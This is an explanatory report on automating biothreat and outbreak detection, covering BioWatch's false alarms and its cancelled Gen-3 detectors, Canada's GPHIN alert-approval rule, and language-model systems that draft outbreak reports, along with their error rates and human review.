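The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003, two years after letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. It installed air samplers in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement, and later expanded the programme to more than 30. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the planned automatic version in *Biosurveillance* (2012) and the whole programme in *Biosurveillance* (2015).

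### From the filter to the conference call

About 600 collectors draw air through filters. Once a day, a technician removes each filter and takes it to a public health laboratory, where staff test it for the DNA of five agents, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia (rabbit fever). They use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA in repeated cycles. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one copy into about a billion.

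Staff first run one screening test per agent. If a test is positive, they run several more that look for other parts of the same agent's DNA. If those are also positive, the finding becomes a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR).

Air sampling takes up to 24 hours, collection and transport up to 4, and laboratory work up to 8. An agent that reaches the filter just after a technician changes it may therefore go undetected for 36 hours, while one that arrives just before the next change is detected in about 12.

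A BAR means the laboratory found matching DNA. It does not establish that the organism was alive, that anyone released it deliberately or that people are in danger. A local committee of public health officials, first responders and others judges those questions together with DHS. According to GAO, the committee's members review known threats, order more laboratory work and join a national conference call, usually one to two hours after their local call. These steps come before any request for emergency medicines. BioWatch is at the flagging level of the five-level scale because people make every decision after the BAR.

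### 149 alarms and no attack

From 2003 through 2014 the programme produced 149 BARs. GAO reports that none was linked to an attack or a threat to public health, so the positive predictive value for attacks was zero. At 600 filters a day, that is about one BAR for every 18,000 filters. Even with this low error rate, every BAR was a false alarm because attacks are so rare.

All 149 came from the tests for *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia. Most came from the tularemia tests, which had detected a harmless relative that lives in the environment and shares some of the bacterium's DNA. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were in city air.

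DHS stopped testing for *Brucella* in 2008, after the CDC moved it to a lower threat category. In 2011 the programme reduced the number of copying cycles a laboratory may run before it must call a sample negative. This limit involves the same trade-off as the alarm threshold in a syndromic system, because each cycle removed doubles, in principle, the amount of DNA a sample must contain to test positive. New screening tests followed, and in December 2012 DHS added tests designed to tell the dangerous *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. There were no more BARs through 2014.

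Much of the improvement is probably due to the better tests, but GAO did not try to establish this, and the yearly count had already varied widely for unexplained reasons. The fix is also not permanent, because bacteria evolve and new relatives appear, and the programme has to keep checking its tests against them.

DHS officials denied that the 149 results were false positives. They argued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds*, that the system had detected something in the environment, even if it proved innocuous. CDC officials and other experts called the results false positives. The DHS argument has some merit where the laboratory found a genuine agent that occurs naturally in soil or animals, since the DNA test was then correct. It fails where the laboratory found a harmless relative of an agent, because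 the test reported an agent that was not there. The distinction matters little to an official deciding whether to evacuate a stadium, since there was no attack in either case.

Nobody knows how many attacks BioWatch would miss. GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, told the Los Angeles Times, "You can't claim it works." DHS told GAO that the system could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but had never worked out how sensitive the equipment must be to do that. Testers cannot release live anthrax in a city, so they used killed or substitute organisms, mostly in closed chambers. The system did detect a substitute in one outdoor demonstration. However, Persons explained in the National Academies' *Enhancing BioWatch Capabilities Through Technology and Collaboration* (2017) that the testers had not varied and measured the concentrations in a way that would yield an estimate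 of sensitivity.

### The alarm in Denver

On the closing day of the 2008 Democratic National Convention in Denver, BioWatch signalled tularemia bacteria at the site where Barack Obama was due to accept the presidential nomination. The Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system* reports that state health officials spent six hours on discussion and further tests, decided that the alarm was wrong, and let the speech go ahead on schedule.

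Officials made the same choice when alarms threatened the 2004 Super Bowl in Houston and the 2006 baseball playoffs. They also did so in Washington in 2005, after considering closing the National Mall. CDC scientists later told White House aides that they would not release emergency medicines based on a BioWatch alarm alone.

A system with the authority to act on its own alarms would presumably have emptied the convention hall, and an evacuation or a mass distribution of antibiotics is hard to undo. The officials' judgment clearly prevented harm here. But their perfect record is weak evidence of skill and can't show whether they would recognise an attack, because a committee that dismissed every BAR without reading it would have the same record. Alarm fatigue may also make officials slower to believe a real alarm.

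### The case for a faster detector

DHS had wanted an automatic replacement from the start. Generation 3 (Gen-3) would be a "laboratory in a box" that collected air, ran PCR every four to six hours and sent the results to officials over a network. Officials would still decide on the response, but no technician or laboratory worker would handle the sample before they received the result.

The argument for automated detection is that it would allow earlier treatment. People who have inhaled a pathogen may avoid illness if they take medicine before symptoms begin, and a result within 6 hours instead of 36 would give officials up to 30 more hours to distribute it. Indoors, a fast result could also let staff close a contaminated station and divert trains. Sandia National Laboratories, which modelled attacks for DHS, found that between 250 and 1,750 subway cars can enter New York's Grand Central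 Terminal in five hours, so diverting trains sooner would leave fewer cars to clean.

Sandia's models also showed that faster detection would reduce casualties, but GAO found that the size of the benefit depended on uncertain assumptions. Many of the estimates assumed that the system had detected the attack, and the infectious dose of anthrax came from animal data. For an agent that takes more than seven days to cause symptoms, a detector that took 4 hours and one that took 36 hours gave similar outcomes. When GAO asked for evidence of the benefits, DHS officials called them "common sense" and pointed to the Sandia models.

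Faster detection can also be a poor use of money if a city pays for it by cutting the staff who distribute medicine. GAO cites an anthrax model by Wein and Craft in which detection after two days followed by a ten-day distribution led to more deaths than detection after five days followed by a two-day distribution.

The filter spends much of the 36 hours in the collector. If technicians changed filters three times a day, the longest delay would fall to about 20 hours. That reduction is more than half of what Gen-3 promised, and people would still do all the work. DHS figures put the annual cost of three changes a day at $205 million, compared with $85 million for one change a day and $96 million for an automatic network, not counting the purchase of the new machines. The case for automating the analysis therefore rests partly on labour costs. It does not support automating the response, because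 the six hours in Denver came after the laboratory result and a faster detector would not have shortened them.

### What the Gen-3 tests showed

DHS tested two candidate machines in 2010 and 2011. One reported agents that were absent and missed agents that were present, and it dropped out. The other completed the programme, with the results that GAO reported in 2012:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
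| Detect all five agents | Detected four; the law prevented a test of the fifth |
| Detect 60 particles per cubic metre of air | Not met; the machine was far less sensitive |
| Report within 6 hours | Met |
| Be available 95% of the time | Met, at 98%, but with frequent repairs |
| No more than 1 false positive in 10 million | Unresolved |

In the field test, 12 machines ran for about 14 weeks in Chicago, indoors and outdoors. The machines failed once every 4.5 days on average. The testers blamed some of the trouble during the trials on traffic fumes and metal dust from train brakes. They did not fully test the network that would carry results to officials, where a hacker who planted a false result might cause an evacuation.

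The machine produced no false positives in Chicago, but the test was too small to show that false alarms would be rare across the full network. At the planned eight cycles a day, 12 machines would complete about 9,400 cycles in 14 weeks. Statistically, the absence of false positives in that many cycles rules out only error rates above roughly 1 in 3,100 cycles. The full network would run 18,576 cycles a day, so the Chicago result was compatible with about six false alarms a day.

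The BioWatch programme itself set the limit of 1 error in 10 million tests. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million tests in a row without an error, which GAO estimated would require 33.5 years of operational testing. The finished network would run that many tests in under a year. DHS could therefore measure the error rate properly only by installing the machines in cities and running them there. DHS later removed the limit from its list of key requirements but kept it as an ordinary requirement.

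### False alarms in a large network

The number of false alarms a year follows from four quantities:

false alarms a year = detectors × agents × cycles a day × 365 × error rate per test

DHS planned 2,322 Gen-3 detectors, each checking for five agents eight times a day. That makes 33.9 million tests a year, 31 times as many as the manual system runs. In the table, the third error rate is the manual system's average for 2003 to 2014, assuming 600 collectors throughout.

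| Error rate per test | 600 collectors, once a day | 600 detectors, 8 times a day | 2,322 detectors, 8 times a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 | 8.8 | 34 |
| 1 in 88,000 | 12 | 100 | 385 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 876 | 3,390 |

A detector as accurate as the old laboratories would thus have increased false alarms from one a month to more than one a day. Local officials told GAO they were concerned that more cycles would mean more chances for error. The requirement of 1 in 10 million is reasonable for the network, though it looks extreme for a single test. (If the limit covers a whole cycle of five tests instead of each test, the first row falls to about two false alarms every three years for the largest network.) If a detectable attack happened once every ten years, officials would still see 34 false alarms for each real one at the required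 rate, and 3,850 at the old rate.

BioWatch's record improved after 2012, but two years without a BAR, or about 2.2 million tests without an error, is still compatible with up to 46 false alarms a year in the full Gen-3 network.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but those caused by harmless bacteria probably are not. If wind carries the bacteria across a city, several detectors may respond, and each may respond again a few hours later. The table would then overstate the number of separate incidents, but those incidents would be harder to dismiss because an attack would also produce a cluster of repeated detections.

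### Why DHS cancelled Gen-3

DHS cancelled the purchase in April 2014, citing cost. It interpreted an analysis of the alternatives as showing that an automatic system's advantages did not justify a complete change of technology. The estimated lifetime cost had risen from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion, and full deployment had been delayed from 2016 to 2022. The question of false alarms was still unresolved when the programme ended.

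In 2007, a DHS official told Congress that Gen-3 would probably be four times cheaper to run. GAO calculated in 2012 that it would instead raise the annual cost about fourfold, from $87 million to $364 million. Each cycle would cost $54 instead of $400, but the plan called for many more detectors and cycles. The lower cost per test had encouraged this expansion, and each additional test could produce a false alarm.

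GAO also found that DHS had settled on an automatic system before seriously comparing it with alternatives. Staff had about six weeks to write the documents justifying the choice. DHS did not directly involve local health officials in setting the technical requirements, although they would have to act on the results. At a National Academies workshop, local health officials said they would need complete confidence in a machine that reported without human interpretation, because they would lose their credibility after a needless evacuation. Automation would also have moved part of the work from the laboratory to the health department, where someone would have to review the machine's data day and night. DHS left the cost of those local staff out of its projections.

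### The successors

In 2018, DHS ended another upgrade effort, which it considered neither feasible nor affordable, according to the published follow-up to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015). DHS then pursued a full replacement, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), which combined air sensors with anomaly-detection software. An earlier upgrade had used sensors that could not distinguish pollen or dust from dangerous agents. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that BD21 would use the same kind of sensors with machine learning in the hope of better results.

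The technology behind BD21 also missed simulated virus in most tests, detecting it in 8 of 168 attempts, according to HSToday, a trade publication. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the sensors would have difficulty detecting finely powdered anthrax and low concentrations of tularemia bacteria, of which 10 to 50 can be enough to infect a person. Software that discards false alarms cannot recover particles that the sensor never registered. DHS delayed its decisions on BD21 in 2021, and Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports a pause pending an assessment of its capabilities.

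BioWatch has kept running, and in 2025 it operated around the clock in 32 metropolitan areas, according to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*, a statement from its parent, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. That office has since closed. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), a blog post, attributes the closure to the fiscal 2026 spending act and says that DHS has dispersed the office's staff and functions. AFCEA, a defence-industry association, reports that the administration's 2027 budget proposal would create a new office within the federal cybersecurity agency and continue to fund BioWatch.

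DHS is still pursuing automation. FedScoop's *DHS seeks information on AI-powered biosurveillance* describes a May 2026 request to industry for ideas, including autonomous biological monitoring. In September, a senior DHS official promised "large investments" and said that about 16 detection technologies were being tested in the New York subway, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). DHS also opened a prize competition that month for algorithms that detect and identify biological threats (Camden, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*, 2026).

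Newsroom America (2026) lists a DHS announcement from November that names eight finalists and describes the goal as detecting both known and unknown threats. Unknown threats are a harder problem than the one BioWatch had with tularemia. PCR tests for DNA chosen in advance, but software meant to detect something new has to recognise when the air is unusual, which requires a good record of what is normally in the air of a subway station. In 2015 a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told GAO that DHS had invested little in collecting this background data.

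## Canada's outbreak alerts and the effect of requiring senior approval

The English syndromic service and BioWatch both left decisions about alarms to people with some relevant training. Canada had a similar arrangement for foreign outbreaks, but in 2018 or 2019 its public health agency began to require a senior manager's approval before its analysts could send an alert. The number of alerts fell from at least 21 a year to one, and the agency sent none about COVID-19.

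The analysts work for the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which the Canadian government and WHO started in 1997 to search the world's news for signs of outbreaks and other health threats. Blench (2008), in *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)*, reports that WHO verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001 and GPHIN picked up 56% of them first. (This figure doesn't measure sensitivity, the share of all outbreaks that GPHIN detected, because WHO was less likely to learn of outbreaks that GPHIN missed.) In November 2002 GPHIN found Chinese-language reports of the outbreak in Guangdong that became known as SARS. The first report in English came eight weeks later, in a business story about a drug company's rising sales.

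Two official reviews have examined the alerts. The first is part of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (March 2021). The second is the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (July 2021), which three outside reviewers wrote at the health minister's request after interviewing more than 55 people.

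### From a news article to an alert

GPHIN's software collects about 7,000 articles a day, mostly from Factiva, a commercial news service that the analysts search with long, frequently revised queries. It groups near-identical copies, labels each article by subject, translates foreign articles into English and scores every article for relevance.

In 2008 the software calculated the score from values attached to keywords. *Global Public Health Surveillance using Media Reports* (Carter, Stojanovic and colleagues, 2020) describes the replacement that went live in 2017, a support vector machine, which is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two groups. It learned from about 1,400 documents to separate first reports of an event from opinion pieces, retrospectives and stories about "Bieber fever".

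The software publishes articles that score above an upper threshold directly to a database that subscribers can search, and it discards those that score below a lower threshold. Analysts read the articles in between and decide whether to publish them, discard them or send an alert. According to the panel, analysts receive about 3,500 articles a day and publish 1,000 to 1,500 of them. Neither Blench nor Carter and colleagues report the threshold values or how often the software discards a relevant article.

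The software therefore acts alone at both ends of the scale, and the greater risk is in what it discards. In Blench's time, analysts also checked the discarded articles for relevant ones. Carter and colleagues write that in the redesigned system, analysts handle only the middle band.

GPHIN's software never had the authority to send an alert. A GPHIN alert is an email containing a news article about an event outside Canada and a note on the source's reliability. In November 2020, 982 people received these emails, more than half of them abroad. Under WHO's stricter definition, the emails are signals rather than alerts because GPHIN only partly verifies them. A separate Daily Report summarises the main articles each morning for just under 500 officials, all in Canada.

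Even in its busiest recent year, GPHIN sent only about one alert for every 42,000 articles collected.

### The change in approval

Blench describes analysts sending alerts as soon as they judged an article to be of immediate concern. Later, the approval level changed twice.

| Period | Who could release an alert | Alerts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | Analysts, until the rule changed | 21 to 61 a year |
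| 2019 | Vice-president | 1, in May |
| 2020, until October | Vice-president | 1, in August |
| From October 2020 | Director | No yearly count in either review |

The counts come from the Auditor General. The audit also gives an average of one or two alerts a month for the earlier years, but 21 to 61 a year works out to about two to five a month. The May 2019 alert was about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda, and the August 2020 alert was about a tick-borne virus in China. GPHIN sent no alerts in the roughly fifteen months between them. The agency did not tell subscribers that the rule had changed, so they had no way of knowing that a lack of alerts was now less informative.

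The Auditor General dates the change to 2018, while the panel dates it to early 2019. The panel found no formal instruction, only emails from early April 2019 in which analysts and managers discussed the upcoming change. It also writes that the agency "raised" the approval level, so someone below the vice-president may already have had to approve alerts.

### How much of the fall the rule explains

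If the panel's date is right, the number of alerts began to fall before the rule requiring senior approval took effect. GPHIN sent no alerts in the first three months of 2019, when even the lowest earlier rate would have produced about five. At that rate, if alerts arise independently of one another, the chance of a quarter with no alerts is about 1 in 190. Managers may have tightened approval informally before anyone wrote about it, or something else was already reducing the number of alerts.

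Software problems are one possible explanation for the fall in alerts. The agency launched the last part of GPHIN's new platform in October 2018, and analysts told the panel that it was slow, that searches gave inconsistent results and that the publishing function often froze. The agency installed none of the developers' fixes for more than two years. GPHIN also lost staff, going from the equivalent of 12.3 full-time employees to 10.9 in the year to March 2020. Alerts may even have been declining for years, which can't be ruled out because the Auditor General gives only a range for 2015 to 2018, not yearly figures.

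The approval rule still seems the most likely main cause of the drop in alerts. The same analysts, on the same faulty platform, kept producing a Daily Report every working morning and publishing articles to the database. Alerts, the only product that needed a vice-president's approval, fell by at least 95%.

How the rule had this effect is less clear. Neither review gives the number of alerts that analysts proposed or that managers refused. Managers could have refused few alerts even if the rule was entirely to blame, because people who expect a refusal or a long wait stop asking. The panel reports that the decision caused the team "significant distress" and that management gave no further direction on how to carry out the work. An analyst with a doubtful report from a distant province could easily put it in the next Daily Report instead of proposing an alert. Canadian officials would then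 see it, but foreign subscribers would not receive it by email.

The usefulness of the missing alerts is also unclear. Some senior leaders thought earlier ones had been premature or unnecessary, and neither review gives the share that turned out to be real events. But GPHIN had been sending only one alert every six to seventeen days, too few to cause much alarm fatigue. A false alert is also far less disruptive than a false BioWatch alarm that empties a stadium, because the recipient only has to read an email and perhaps make some enquiries. The panel accepts false positives as a normal part of this kind of surveillance. However, GPHIN handled them badly by reporting the outcome of an alert in the Daily Report, so foreign recipients got the warning by email without the correction.

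### What GPHIN detected in December 2019

The analyst on duty found the first signs of COVID-19 at 10:30 pm Eastern time on 30 December 2019, in news coverage of a pneumonia outbreak in China. The 31 December Daily Report cited articles from Agence France-Presse and the South China Morning Post. Shortly after 9 am on 1 January, GPHIN's management sent a special report to the agency's president and to the Chief Public Health Officer. The president informed the health minister's office and three other parts of the government. On 2 January, the Chief Public Health Officer wrote to her counterparts in the provinces and territories.

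GPHIN identified the outbreak on the same day as ProMED, a mailing list run by disease experts, and BlueDot, a private company. The panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected it sooner. GPHIN's analysts later searched the previous months of data for anything they had overlooked and found nothing.

GPHIN sent no alert, either then or when the virus left China and reached Canada. Agency officials told the Auditor General that the analysts had not proposed an alert, and that none was needed because other international sources had already shared the news. The second reason is weak. The outbreak clearly met the agency's criteria, which called for an alert when an event was unusual and could have a serious impact or spread. Every GPHIN alert also links to an article that someone else has already published, so officials could use the same reason against almost any alert. The reviews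 do not establish whether the analysts agreed that an alert would add nothing or had given up on the procedure.

The panel does not say directly whether an alert would have changed the response, but its timeline suggests the effect in Canada would have been small. An alert sent at 10:30 pm would have reached Canadian officials about ten hours before the Daily Report. It would have reached about 500 people abroad, far fewer than ProMED's nearly 80,000 subscribers. An extra warning from a trusted source might still have persuaded a few foreign officials to act sooner, though neither review offers evidence of this.

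Canada lost much more time after detection. The agency's leaders had the news within 35 hours, but the agency rated the overall impact of the virus as low in four consecutive risk assessments. It raised the rating to high on 16 March, 75 days after the special report, when the country had 401 confirmed cases. The Auditor General found that the agency had used a method that was still being piloted and was designed to describe an outbreak at one moment, not to judge whether it might become a pandemic. The government took some measures in the meantime, including airport screening from 22 January.

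COVID-19 is a poor test of the approval rule because several systems detected the outbreak at once. The rule would do the most harm when GPHIN is nearly alone in detecting something, as it may have been with the Chinese reports of November 2002. Neither official review looked for such a case among the alerts that GPHIN did not send in 2019 and 2020.

### Review by an analyst and approval by a manager

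The analyst and the vice-president were each a "human in the loop", but they could contribute different things. The analyst judges whether a report is credible and serious. Several of GPHIN's analysts have medical degrees from their countries of origin, and between them they can read the articles in the original languages and know which newspapers to trust.

GPHIN staff later examined 502 news articles from the week after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency (Przepiorkowski, Norzin and colleagues, 2025, *Differences in sensationalism in international news media reporting of COVID-19*). They judged 45% of the Spanish articles sensational but only 14% of the Russian ones. The samples were small, about 50 articles in each language, and the ratings were partly subjective. Still, a reader who relies on the tone of a machine translation could easily misjudge how serious an event is.

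When managers review an alert, they decide whether the agency should send it in its own name. Some senior leaders feared that foreign readers would take an alert for the official position of the Canadian government. This worry is reasonable, since rumours of disease can damage a country's trade and tourism. But managers need to understand the alerts to weigh that risk, and the panel found that some of the senior managers who directly oversaw GPHIN could not describe the alerts' purpose or audience. It also observed that the managers above GPHIN might not always have included enough people with public health expertise.

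The agency told the Auditor General that it had changed the rule to ensure appropriate awareness of emerging issues and a proper response to them. Copying the vice-president on each alert would have ensured awareness without giving anyone a veto. A disclaimer that the report was unverified and did not represent the government's view would have addressed much of the diplomatic concern.

The rule also, oddly, restricted experienced analysts more than GPHIN's software. The software could publish an article to a database with about 1,000 subscribers, including foreign governments and WHO, without anyone's consent, while an analyst needed a vice-president's consent to email many of the same people a link to it. An email attracts more attention than a database entry, but an early warning is meant to attract attention.

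On the five-level scale, the rule moved the analysts from acting to recommending. Before the rule, analysts could decide to send an alert themselves. Afterwards, a busy executive had to approve each one, even during GPHIN's evening shift, which runs until midnight. A middle option was for the analyst to notify a manager and send the alert half an hour later unless the manager objected. The manager could still have stopped a bad alert, but a slow reply would no longer have blocked a good one.

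### The panel's recommendations and what followed

The agency had lowered the approval level before the panel reported. Under a written procedure introduced in October 2020, the analysts on shift discuss a possible alert with a senior epidemiologist. They consider WHO's questions about an event's severity and spread, and also whether the source is credible, whether the cause is unknown and whether effective control measures exist. An analyst then explains the case orally to the director of the Office of Situational Awareness, who approves the alert. The panel welcomed this procedure and suggested that GPHIN's manager, who is one level closer to the analysts, might be able to approve alerts instead.

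The panel made 36 recommendations. It wanted alerts to remain a core function and managers to have enough public health expertise to understand them. It also wanted GPHIN to state how much analysis lies behind its products, and the agency to consider sending foreign subscribers something like the Daily Report. To address the weakness that COVID-19 had exposed, it proposed a Risk Assessment Office that would take up GPHIN's signals, coordinate their verification and report back to the analysts. The panel asked the agency to install the overdue software fixes, replace the technical adviser who had left in 2017, and document how analysts label articles, because the relevance classifier is trained on those labels.

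An agency official later told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the agency had streamlined its decisions on alerts and was clarifying its terminology. In that answer, the official did not give a count of alerts or say who now approved them.

GPHIN was still operating in 2025. Przepiorkowski and colleagues describe the same combination of machine filtering and human analysts, with Hindi now among its languages. By then, newer systems had begun using language models to draft outbreak reports. A yearly count of GPHIN's alerts since October 2020 would show whether the number recovered once a director could approve them.

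## Language models that read the news and draft outbreak reports

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was an early attempt to estimate disease from web searches. It used the share of searches on flu-related terms to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, before the CDC published its own figures. Google had chosen the terms by testing 50 million candidates against only 1,152 data points, so some terms matched past flu seasons by chance. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point were more than double the CDC's figure. They attribute much of the error to drift, because Google kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting further search terms, and the formula counted the extra searches as extra illness. News coverage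 may also have led healthy people to search, but they point out that one season's panic cannot explain two years of overestimates.

Newer systems process news articles with large language models. These programs learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage, which lets them summarise, translate and answer questions. The relevance classifier at GPHIN, Canada's outbreak network, could only score an article, but a language model can also draft the report about it, which used to be an analyst's job.

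### BEACON and EIOS 2.0

Boston University and HealthMap, an older outbreak-news service, launched the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network (BEACON) in April 2025. The blog post *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026) describes how it works. Its language model had extra training on 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) covering 31 languages and 16 priority pathogens. BEACON runs several agents, programs that each use the model to carry out a task under their own written instructions. The agents extract the key facts from an item, assess the credibility of its source, rate severity and urgency, and draft a report. Editorial staff review and expand each draft before publication.

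Most of the input comes from software that searches the web. People can also submit observations. Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool* explains that the model turns these into reports for expert review too.

BEACON is at the "recommend" level of the five-level scale because an editor must approve each report before it goes out. But the software selects the facts and assesses the source before the editor sees a draft, without anyone having to read the article. Editors may never see an item that doesn't become a draft. To check a draft properly, an editor has to open the original article, which may be in a language they cannot read. Physicians sometimes accept wrong advice from language models, and an editor could likewise accept a draft that is fluent but wrong.

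EIOS 2.0, the 2025 version of WHO's platform, is only at the flagging level because people still do the verification and assessment. No person sees the removal of duplicates or the keyword filtering at the start.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has used language models to extract facts from EIOS data. *The Digital Health Perspectives* (JRC, July 2026) presents the resulting tools as prototypes that could be developed for operational use. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) is preparing nine pilot countries for Epi+, a multilingual event-based platform. *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (ECDC, 2026) describes training for 40 national specialists in November, ahead of a rollout in 2027.

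### Four kinds of error

Suppose a local newspaper reports that 14 people in a district are in hospital with fever and three have died. Doctors suspect dengue, and the article adds that an outbreak in the next district killed 40 people last year. Software can mishandle this article in several ways.

| Error | Example | What a reviewer needs to see to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The draft gives 40 deaths, or calls the dengue confirmed | The original article |
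| Relevance | The software discards the article because it names no confirmed disease | The discarded articles |
| Duplication | Three newspapers carry the story and the software counts three outbreaks, or it merges two separate outbreaks | All the articles in the group |
| Invention | The draft mentions a laboratory result that appears in no article | The original article |

An editor who compares the draft with the article can catch extraction errors and inventions, but not a wrongly discarded article.

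### How the JRC extracts facts from outbreak notices

The JRC's *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (2024) tested extraction on posts from the expert mailing list ProMED and on WHO's Disease Outbreak News. In *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of open models had performed as well as commercial ones or better, and they built a daily pipeline on that result.

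Each day, the software collects new WHO notices and gives them to three language models. It prompts each model for the disease, country, date, and numbers of cases and deaths, with instructions to answer "None" for any missing item. The software first summarises notices longer than about 6,000 words, and later steps cannot recover any fact the summary omits. One model correctly extracted 15 cases and 13 deaths from a notice about Nipah virus in Kerala, India.

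The three models then vote on each item. If they give 15, 17 and 15 cases, the database records 15. For names, the software first groups synonyms such as "dengue" and "breakbone fever".

Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each gets the case count wrong in 10% of notices. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong in only 2.8% of notices. But two of the three models are small ones built on the same base model, Mistral. If those two always made the same mistakes, they would outvote the third every time and the error rate would remain 10%. The real figure is probably in between. Voting also does not catch a mistake in the notice itself, because all three models read the same text.

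The pipeline publishes its results without human approval. The risk is modest, because WHO staff have already verified the outbreaks and the output is a database for research and analysis. The pipeline would probably be less accurate on local news than on WHO notices, because local news mixes suspected with confirmed cases and old outbreaks with new ones.

The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), a notice from August, describes exploratory research in which AI helped synthesise scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. The Centre still considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance, and that oversight takes time, which reduces the gain in speed.

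*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a small randomised trial in Japan by Ishikane and colleagues, tested whether summaries from OpenAI's o3 model helped five experienced reviewers extract information from research papers on mpox more quickly. The nine tasks completed with summaries took an average of 27.5 minutes each, and the eleven completed without them took 34.5. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster, so chance could explain the difference.

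Ishikane and colleagues also reported 100% accuracy. Challener and O'Horo (2026) object in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* that the software processed only the first 10,000 characters of each paper and filled in fields such as time, place and person, which a reader could find in the abstract. None of the fields was specifically for quantitative results. The accuracy figure therefore gives little reason to trust a model with case and death counts, which matter most in an outbreak report.

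### Relevance, duplication and invention

Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiGator*, tested a system that carries out every step from news article to outbreak report. EpiGator filters articles by keyword, then uses a language model trained for the task to select those about ongoing outbreaks. It extracts the details of each event, groups related articles and writes one summary per group. Wu and colleagues compared the output with outbreak reports written by medical specialists.

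This test is harder than extraction from a tidy notice because a mistake at any step can spoil the final report. The test alone does not show which step failed. If an outbreak is missing, the keyword filter may have discarded the article, the model may have classified it as irrelevant, or the software may have merged the outbreak with another event. The specialists' reports are also an imperfect standard, as the analysts' decisions were in the English classifier study.

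*ARIES* (Wattamwar and Akwafuo, 2026) cites work by Sara De Luca in which language models classified outbreak news with 90.2% precision in case studies of COVID-19 and of mpox in Europe. Precision is the same as positive predictive value, so about one positive label in ten was wrong. Relevant articles were common during both of these well-known epidemics, so precision would probably be lower in a quiet year.

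India's Health Sentinel processes news in 13 languages, and *Health Sentinel* (2025) reports that it has identified over 95,000 unique health events since April 2022. That is a workload of roughly 80 events a day, similar to the number of daily alarms that England's syndromic analysts once received. Experts at the National Centre for Disease Control shortlisted over 3,500 of the events, about one in 27. The rest may include real outbreaks that were too small to need national attention.

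To avoid counting one outbreak many times, Health Sentinel links pairs of articles with similar texts and groups all articles connected by these links. If article A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three can end up in one group even if A and C describe different outbreaks. Stricter linking would break such chains but leave more duplicates. The better choice depends on whether missing a second outbreak is worse than having a few extra items to read.

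The JRC's July report lists hallucination, in which a model invents information, as a limitation. Consoli and colleagues tell their models "do not invent", which may help, but someone still has to compare the answer with the original text, and needs clear references to do so. When Wattamwar and Akwafuo ran ARIES with GPT-4o, an older model, one source list contained placeholders such as "Link to relevant studies" instead of links.

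### ARIES and EpiGuard

ARIES answers questions about outbreaks. A "manager" agent divides each question among three others, which search medical papers, CDC statistics and WHO's outbreak notices. The manager then looks for contradictions, such as a low WHO risk rating alongside a jump in deaths, and writes a briefing.

Wattamwar and Akwafuo tested ARIES with one question about mpox and four combinations of models. The answers ranged from 323 words with 3 sources to 2,962 words with 20 sources. They compared them mainly on those two measures and preferred the longest. They report no error rates and did not compare ARIES with human analysts, so their conclusion that its speed and cross-checking exceed "manual capabilities" is unsupported. ARIES also depends on published papers, official statistics and notices that WHO has already released, so it may summarise a known outbreak well but is poorly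 suited to finding a new one.

EpiGuard, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, goes further and assigns risk levels itself. Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiGuard*, describe a platform that covers more than 50 diseases. It monitors official data, forecasts the next four weeks and writes a report with recommended actions. Software checks the report, and Wei and colleagues describe no human review before the user receives it. When there is enough history, EpiGuard assigns the highest level for which either condition holds:

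| Level | Latest figure | Forecast for the next four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | At or above the 90th percentile of past figures | Exceeds the highest past figure |
| Warning | At or above the 75th percentile | Reaches the 90th percentile |
| Watch | At or above the median | Rising |
| OK | Below the median | None of the above |

These thresholds would produce many high ratings even when nothing unusual was happening. If a disease has no long-term trend, its latest figure will be at or above the 90th percentile in about one week in ten. A region with 50 such diseases would therefore average about five rated Critical each week, and another seven or eight rated Warning. The percentiles are also not adjusted for season, so ordinary flu could be rated Critical every winter.

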